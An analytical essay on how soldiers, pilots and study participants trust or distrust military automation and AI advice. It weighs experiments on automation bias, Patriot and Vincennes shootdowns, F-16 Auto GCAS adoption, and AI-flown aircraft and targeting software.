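When Kahn and colleagues combined these and two other statements into a single trust score, cadets and civilians scored almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score had no significant link with following wrong advice either. Reporting only this score would have hidden the doubt about AI's accuracy, which is probably the most relevant attitude when deciding whether to accept its answer. Kahn and colleagues do not test whether responses to that one statement predicted errors.

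### Whether training made the difference

The researchers compared cadets with civilians, not trained cadets with untrained ones, although *Defense One* reported the study under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). West Point selects its students carefully, so they may have differed from other people their age before they started classes. In the statistical model, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. Horowitz told *Defense One* that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

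Skill at the task is another possible explanation. People who can identify an aircraft for themselves don't need to follow bad advice, and the cadets were much better at this in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure skill well. If people simply guessed on five two-way choices, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the civilians' scores had one of 25. Most of the variation in the civilians' scores could therefore be chance, and adjusting for those scores leaves much of the real difference in skill unaccounted for.

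The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer. But by 2025 many young people had seen AI give confident wrong answers, which could have made them slower to change their minds when an AI disagreed.

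The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45% took part, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. These volunteers may also have been more diligent or more interested in AI than their classmates. The study is good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, but weak evidence that West Point taught them to do so.

### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a real system

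A larger military study suggests that personnel rely too little on a machine's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting. The abstract, as quoted by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part and showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". They were especially averse when a strike risked high collateral damage, and less so when the system explained its recommendations.

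These soldiers had to decide whether to risk civilian lives. That decision may have no right answer, unlike the West Point cadets' task of identifying aircraft, so a soldier who rejects the AI's recommendation may be showing restraint. A commenter on Schneier's post writes that the experiments compared AI with human analysts. If so, the "aversion" may be a preference for one source over another, which is not necessarily a mistake.

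The large sample and realistic system make this important evidence against the idea that soldiers routinely defer to machines. It doesn't rule out deference in simpler tasks, or among tired operators who have used a system for months.

### A robot's opinion about whom to kill

People deferred much more in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Before the trials, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

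The first experiment had 135 university students. Some sat opposite a life-sized humanoid robot, and others saw it projected on a wall. In the second experiment, 423 American adults took part online, each with one of three on-screen machines.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
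| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance had little effect. Students followed the projected robot as readily as the one in the room. Online participants changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of those with a plain machine that displayed its answers as text.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The students did trust the robot more than it deserved, but they had little chance to discover this. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with them in about eight of the 12 trials. This one agreed in six, and few people would notice the difference.

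Participants also had good reason to expect the robot to do well, because the task mostly tested memory and a computer can easily remember eight symbols. The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but online participants still rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. People might defer less to a machine in a task that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a man with a shovel is planting a bomb.

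Students who switched to the robot's identification had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100, and they rated their confidence in the new answer at 48. Students who kept their first answer had started at 66. In many cases, participants seem to have relied on the robot because they were unsure of themselves, without being any more confident in its answer than in their own.

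The experiments had no human adviser, so they don't show that people defer to a robot more than they would to a person. Participants were less willing to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. A machine that wrongly recommends an attack may therefore meet more resistance than one that wrongly advises against it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting and that other researchers should test people with military experience.

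### A robot adviser in a moral dilemma

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who took part in realistic command exercises over three months. An adviser helped the cadets gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot with an expressive face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. They answered on a five-point scale that ran from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to the reverse, with about four million. After they chose, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they answered again. The same adviser then recommended the opposite, that they minimise civilian deaths, and they made a final choice.

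| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first recommendation | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Of those, changed again after the second | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Tossell and colleagues conclude that the robot was as influential as the person. The two rates are almost the same, but the groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points. The robot could have been considerably more or less persuasive than the person.

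Many cadets considered the robot's advice but doubted its moral judgement. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another objected that it "only sees the end goal". Others thought it lacked honour and empathy, or did not understand the whole situation. One cadet considered the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice, which matches Wood's distinction between trusting a system to be capable and trusting it to be ethical. Cadets with a human adviser were sometimes just as dismissive (one called him "an idiot"), but none questioned whether he could reason morally.

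Very few cadets said they had simply done what the adviser told them. Those who moved toward the first recommendation usually gave its reasoning as their own, writing that fewer people would die. They may have found the argument convincing whatever its source. A cadet can distrust a robot's morals and, without contradiction, accept its argument about the number of deaths.

Some cadets might also have changed their choice without any advice, because the researchers asked them to think again. The study had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and the second favoured the civilians, whom many had wanted to protect from the start. About half of those who changed after the first recommendation returned to their original choice. Because the dilemma has no agreed answer, the results show that the robot influenced the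 cadets but can't show whether they relied on it too much.

### Why reluctant people follow advice

Survey respondents usually judge whether a machine is good enough to be given some power. A participant in an advice experiment has to decide whether the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Someone can answer no to the first question and yes to the second without changing their opinion of the machine.

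Suppose an officer believes that a program identifies vehicles correctly 75% of the time, and thinks that it should reach 95% before an army lets it choose targets. In a survey, this officer opposes giving it that power. Later, the officer is 55% sure that a blurred shape is a truck, and the program calls it a tank. If it must be one or the other and their errors are independent, the chance that the program is right is

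(0.75 × 0.45) / (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 71%

The officer should therefore accept the program's identification, although 71% may be far too low to justify firing. Participants in the drone experiments were in a similar position, since their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100 and they thought the robot was good at the task. A machine doesn't have to be very reliable to change the minds of people who can't check its answers.

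This explanation doesn't account for people who had better evidence available. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning from the cockpit's alert system. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

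The pilots knew the right rule but didn't apply it, and they may not have noticed the lapse because they misremembered what they had seen. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A pilot who wrongly remembers checking the other indicators will report being a careful user of automation. Surveys of experienced operators may therefore overstate how often they check a machine's output, even if everyone answers honestly.

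Checking also takes effort each time, while agreeing with a rule in a questionnaire takes almost none. A person who distrusts a machine and intends to check it may still skip the check when busy. The students in Skitka's experiment had to track a moving target while watching the gauges, and they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

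The machines in most of these experiments gave wrong advice far more often than a system an army had accepted into service would. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and most of the robot's objections in the drone task were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of an accurate system might therefore follow a larger share of its wrong advice than the cadets did, although they would receive much less of it.

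Participants also faced no consequences for a wrong answer, while an officer who attacks the wrong target may kill civilians and face an investigation. The evidence is mixed on whether responsibility makes people more careful. In the research by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

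Most participants decided alone and could ignore the machine without consequences. In a headquarters, an analyst may have to explain to a superior who expects quick results why they rejected a recommendation, and may assume that someone else will check a target before an attack. Soldiers can also compare a system's output with radio reports or another sensor, which participants in the drone task could not do. These differences could raise or lower reliance, so laboratory rates are a poor predictor of how often a particular unit will follow a machine's advice.

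The number of decisions may also matter. Participants judged only ten aircraft or 12 photographs. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) treats the scale and speed at which decision-support systems can generate targets as a separate issue from how people respond to each recommendation. An analyst who checks the first ten targets of a shift carefully may not check the two-hundredth as carefully, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

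## Air-defence accidents and what investigators blamed

Air-defence accidents show how trained crews used automation when lives depended on it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Investigators found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system, but also found faults largely unrelated to trust.

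### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for it. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the crew had followed its rules for self-defence.

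The symbol was wrong because the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but a power failure may have disabled that mode too, in which case the codes would have made no difference.

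The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", according to the board. Their training covered general types of threat, but not the particular threats from Iraq or how to spot a false alarm. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, though waiting might have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

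Firing on the symbol was a commission error, but it is less clear that the crew trusted the machine too much. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had gauges that contradicted their computer aid, whereas the Patriot crew's one quick check, for an IFF reply, seemed to confirm the system's classification. The lack of a reply was already one of the system's reasons for classifying the Tornado as a missile, so the crew was partly counting the same evidence twice.

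### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day or two later, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him, mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, an academic study of air-defence accidents, states that he destroyed the battery, but Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports only that he bombed a radar.

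The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents. Its public summary leaves out how the Patriot system classified the F-16, what the Patriot crew saw and how long anyone had to decide. The F-16 incident is therefore weak evidence about trust in Patriot. The warning the pilot acted on was correct, but he was mistaken about whose radar it was.

The F/A-18 accident on 2 April happened despite a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

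Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

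Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew it had fired at an aircraft. He doesn't say how much time the crew had, but *Meaning-less Human Control* says that Patriot operators have a few seconds to veto an automatic engagement.

According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The problem was that he had lost track of what the machine would do when he gave an order, not that he had accepted its advice to fire. A questionnaire about how accurate he thought Patriot was would not have revealed this.

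### Crews trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. The encrypted IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board thought this approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq. Patriot engaged nine missiles there while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of false alarms was dangerous.

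Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more often ambiguous. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came away very confident in it, and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

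That confidence may have rested on an inaccurate estimate of Patriot's performance. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the overall share below 9%. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the Army was right to base its trust on Patriot's record but overestimated how well the system had performed.

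Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. His warning is better evidence than a diagnosis made after the accidents, because he wrote it 11 years earlier and hindsight could not have influenced it. But Hawley admits that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur and very poor at predicting how many or when. The paper therefore supports his view that the Army's training made such accidents more likely, but it does not show by how much.

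Some Patriot crews had doubts about the system. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes a reporter embedded with them, who recalled false missile tracks that left operators wondering whether a target was real. An isolated crew with a minute to act may have had similar doubts and no way to resolve them.

Crews in later accidents were also isolated or rushed. The launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, was operating without its usual command vehicle and search radar. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret its data and, by Iran's account, could not reach its commanders. Nobody outside Iran seems to know whether the crew's system was in automatic mode, so the case provides little evidence about trust.

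Hawley writes that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong and teaches crews to question its classifications. But it still moves soldiers to other jobs before they become fully proficient, and similar mistakes still happen in tests when events don't follow the script. Hawley also warns that in a mass missile attack, operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed.

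### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Navy's Aegis system, which combines radar, displays and missile control. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used.

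The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the aircraft was doing | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | At 900 feet, 47 miles away | Aegis starts tracking it |
| 06:50 | Climbing, about 40 miles away | An operator picks up a military IFF code and announces an F-14 fighter |
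| 06:51 | Climbing, 28 miles away | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, about 20 miles away | The captain holds fire, and warnings continue |
| 06:53 | Still climbing, about 15 miles away | A crew member starts to report that it is descending |
| 06:54 | At 13,500 feet, 8 miles away when hit | The captain turns the firing key, and missiles hit 38 seconds later |

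The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, but a petty officer reported that it was descending, and was yelling by the end. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and say it aloud. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the report of a descent without checking the correct altitude on his own console. The captain, who was concentrating on the gunboats, had less than a minute to make his final decision.

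### Whether the crew distrusted Aegis

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, which would make it an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew failed to recognise this. *Meaning-less Human Control* notes that others call the case "under-trust", but puts more weight on how hard it was to work with such a complex system.

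Kahn and colleagues rely on a 2018 magazine article for their claim. The Navy's investigation supports only the part about the climb. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft; people had to do that. The data fitted an airliner and included a civilian IFF code, but a military aircraft could have sent the same code. The crew had entered the aircraft into Aegis as an "F-14", so an officer who looked up its identity would have found the crew's own mistake.

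The adviser on the *Vincennes* never looked at the altitude that would have corrected him, so he did not reject it. His testimony still gives the theory some support. He said he had realised that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he had worked with and thought reliable. That could be distrust of the machine or, just as easily, trust in his colleagues.

The crew also relied too much on a military IFF code that appeared only once, early in the flight, and identified the aircraft as an F-14 largely on that basis. The code may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport until an operator moved its search window by hand. A general distrust of Aegis would not explain why the crew accepted this reading and ignored another that was correct.

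The crew's expectation of an attack explains both errors better. Medical experts the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the holiday weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iranian patrol plane was in a position to guide an attacker.

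Stress probably made matters worse. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship lean sharply. Stress could explain why nobody checked the altitude, but it takes expectation to explain why the mistake made the aircraft seem more threatening.

*Meaning-less Human Control* reports that the captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had the same radar data but decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. This suggests that the data alone did not cause the error. But the *Sides* had a different crew and was not at the centre of the gunfight, so the comparison can't separate the effects of expectation from those of stress. Even the calmer crew's specialists recognised the airliner's civilian code only at about the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

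A design fault may have led to the false reports that the airliner was descending. *Meaning-less Human Control* describes how Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy plane's descent. On this account, the crew member trusted accurate data but was misled by the system's numbering. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought instead that the petty officer could not have been reading from his display. The investigators never fully reconciled the crew's reports with the tapes.

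Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching his ship and ignoring his warnings. If Crowe was right, the *Vincennes* might have fired even if everyone on board had read the altitude correctly.

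### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into the way it works. Both systems can identify tracks, recommend attacks and, in some modes, fire without further human action. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews with rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track and, according to Kahn and colleagues, taught them to be sceptical of the equipment.

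The argument is strong where it concerns the Army. The two systems are similar enough that technology alone can't explain why the services used them differently. The Army manual that made automatic mode the default dates from 2002, a year before the accidents, so nobody wrote it to explain them. The British board and the Defense Science Board separately describe crews trained to trust the system. When crews rely on the machine as their manual and instructors taught them to, that reliance is partly the Army's decision.

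The evidence about the Navy is thin. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so its warnings about faulty equipment may be lessons from that accident and can't show what the crew had learned in 1988. Under the same manual, sailors who are short of time and can't get a correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule doesn't teach sceptical judgement, and a Patriot crew that followed it would have fired at the Tornado.

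The comparison also rests on very few accidents, which happened 15 years apart in different kinds of battle, so it can't show that Navy crews accept fewer wrong classifications than Army crews. To test this, researchers would need to give both groups the same tracks in a simulator, with the same errors and time limits.

At the time of the *Vincennes* accident, American orders in the Gulf required ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This doctrine meant that the crew had to find proof that the airliner was harmless, whether or not they trusted the computer. Crist ordered a correction to the rule after the accident.

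### What accidents leave out

Accident reports rarely include the times when the same habits worked. Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements in Iraq, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the other nine had stopped a real missile and that the ninth probably had. Crews that refused to fire at anything the system reported would have spared both aircraft, but they would not have stopped those missiles.

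Even the 18% doesn't measure automation bias, because it leaves out false tracks at which nobody fired. Crews fired at two false missiles, which would be 100% of the total if Patriot reported only two during the war, but 1% if it reported 200. The embedded reporter's account suggests there were more than two, but the public reports give no total.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the missile after launch, though it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. Once investigators know that the target was a friendly jet, they can easily pick out the clues that pointed to one, but the officer had to find those clues among many others while believing that a ballistic missile was on its way.

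When a military changes its rules after one accident, it can make the opposite kind more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the captain had watched it approach and decided not to fire. The Navy then made clear to commanders that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and the captain of the *Vincennes* was working under those rules a year later. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out whether the restriction would have let any through.

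The officials who assign blame may have something to protect. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Navy leaders feared the *Vincennes* accident would hurt the reputation of Aegis, but that early findings blamed the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had wrongly told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. He still reviewed the investigation, and his review held Iran mainly responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that he and the defence secretary also found no crew member negligent.

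*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that verdicts of "human error" distract from how automation limits what operators can do. That criticism is only partly fair to the *Vincennes* investigation, since Crowe also recommended better displays, including a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. It applies even less to the Tornado inquiry. Britain's junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and the British board criticised its own side's equipment and flight planning as well as Patriot. Its findings are therefore more credible than if it had blamed only the Americans.

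Blaming the machine can also be convenient. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, the Army knew before 2003 that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but treated this as a software problem and repeatedly promised that a fix was close. It did not properly warn its operators, so they went to war with more confidence in the system than was justified.

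## Trust in systems already in service

The best-documented case of people learning to trust a military machine through use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a computer system that can take control of an F-16 fighter. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or passing out under high g-forces. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, 2024).

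Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Pilots can also switch the system off, so it only protects them if they trust it enough to leave it on.

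Many pilots did not want the system at first, even though it might save lives. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance" from them.

### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three aims, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid a collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots may turn off a system that interferes with their flying, and it protects nobody when it is off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but pilots find it so annoying that they use it for only half of their flying. If the risk is the same throughout, it prevents 49% of all crashes. A version that prevents 90% when it is on, and that pilots leave on 95% of the time, prevents about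 86%.

The designers therefore had to find out when an automatic pull-up would feel like interference. Pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety at that limit. The system had to act after that point but while the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. The designers called this interval the "nuisance budget" and measured it in time, whereas earlier efforts had used height. Time is the better measure because a jet flying level at 500 feet may be safe, while one diving steeply from 5,000 feet may have only seconds left.

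For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also trusted it because it had worked reliably in tests and used a manoeuvre they already flew. Two arrows on their display move towards each other as a crash approaches, so the pilots could anticipate when the system would act.

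Test pilots had seen the system work many times in planned dives that most pilots would never make. Everyday flying in squadrons was a harder test of pilots' trust.

### Three years with F-16 pilots

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots at operational units. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results for each year.

| | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust | Activation rate |
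|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| **Year 2** | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| **Year 3** | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Lyons does not define the activation rate, but it appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it off, or turned it off for formation flights. Yet *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) concluded from that year's interviews that pilots generally trusted it appropriately. Pilots kept a "healthy skepticism", and some blamed faults on hardware, not the whole system. Blaming the hardware protects trust, but it helps pilots calibrate that trust only if the hardware was at fault.

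A video did much to change pilots' minds about Auto GCAS. A student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a turn of up to 8.4 g, and the aircraft dived steeply until Auto GCAS pulled it up. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes the declassified recording. Lyons calls this rescue the "tipping point" in the second year and writes that it had become almost legendary by the third.

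The recording showed pilots that the system could save them when they could not save themselves, which is the main reason to have it. One rescue is little evidence of how often the system works. Few pilots could learn from their own experience that it could save them, because there has been only about one rescue a year since late 2014, in a fleet of hundreds of aircraft. In September 2016, Giardina reported in *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* that the system had saved four pilots. The latest count, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

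Unnecessary activations reduced pilots' trust. In the second year, pilots became concerned about a new kind of unnecessary activation, but by the third year their trust was very high. By then a fix was on its way, and pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it. Similarly, operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant coped better with constant faults than with erratic ones.

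While the rescues became famous, pilots also gained experience, training improved, and instructors had pilots practise with a function that performs the same recovery on demand. The study can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the rise in trust. Lyons doesn't say whether the same pilots answered each year, and the number of survey responses fell by almost half, so some of the rise could reflect a change in who took part.

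It is also hard to say whether "very high" trust was the right amount. The system was designed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had occurred before, and its record of rescues is good evidence that it works. But the count of rescues comes from the manufacturer and covers only successes. To estimate the system's reliability in service, researchers would also need to know how many crashes it failed to prevent and how often it intervened unnecessarily.

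Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots who overtrusted the system might fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could encourage this by showing pilots how close they were to the limit. By the third year, pilots were using the arrows in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). The arrows could make strafing safer by warning pilots more clearly, or more dangerous if pilots dive lower because of the warning. Records of how low pilots flew before and after they had the arrows would help to settle this.

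Armed forces have continued to adopt the system. Israel will install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy will fit it to two of its carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Aircraft flown by AI

Auto GCAS has an easy task in one respect, because everybody agrees that the aircraft should not hit the ground. An AI that flies a whole mission has to make many decisions that good pilots might disagree about.

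Researchers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots what would most hinder their trust in a robotic wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that takes orders from a pilot in another jet. Common answers were extra workload, doubts about reliability and the lack of a human decision-maker. For a system to prevent collisions between aircraft, the pilots worried mainly about reliability and interference. They had read short descriptions of both systems but had used neither, so this evidence is more like the surveys of soldiers than the study of Auto GCAS.

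The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) to teach AI to dogfight and to study pilots' trust in it. Its software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. Lyons lists ACE among the Air Force laboratory's work on trust but gives no results from it.

Later announcements mostly concern what the aircraft can do. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported that an AI had flown the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights, using data from an operational sensor. This is evidence of the AI's trustworthiness under test conditions, but it doesn't show whether pilots trust it. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, the AI's true failure rate could still plausibly be about one in ten.

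*DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in July that other F-16s had begun flying with AI while a human remained on the loop. A pilot supervising an AI has to decide how closely to watch it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) treats this division of attention as a central problem and explores ways to calibrate it without adding to the pilot's workload.

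The uncrewed wingmen are at an earlier stage. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025 and were awaiting a possible production order in February 2026, according to a news summary by AIAA, an American aerospace society. These milestones don't show whether a pilot in combat would send a wingman ahead or be afraid to fly beside it.

### Maven in the war against Iran

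Militaries have used targeting software in war far more than AI-flown fighters. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's main targeting system, which the American company Palantir builds. Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

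Maven's image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time, order the strike, and watch the result. The software ranks the options, and a person chooses among them. Maven also includes large language models that can answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action.

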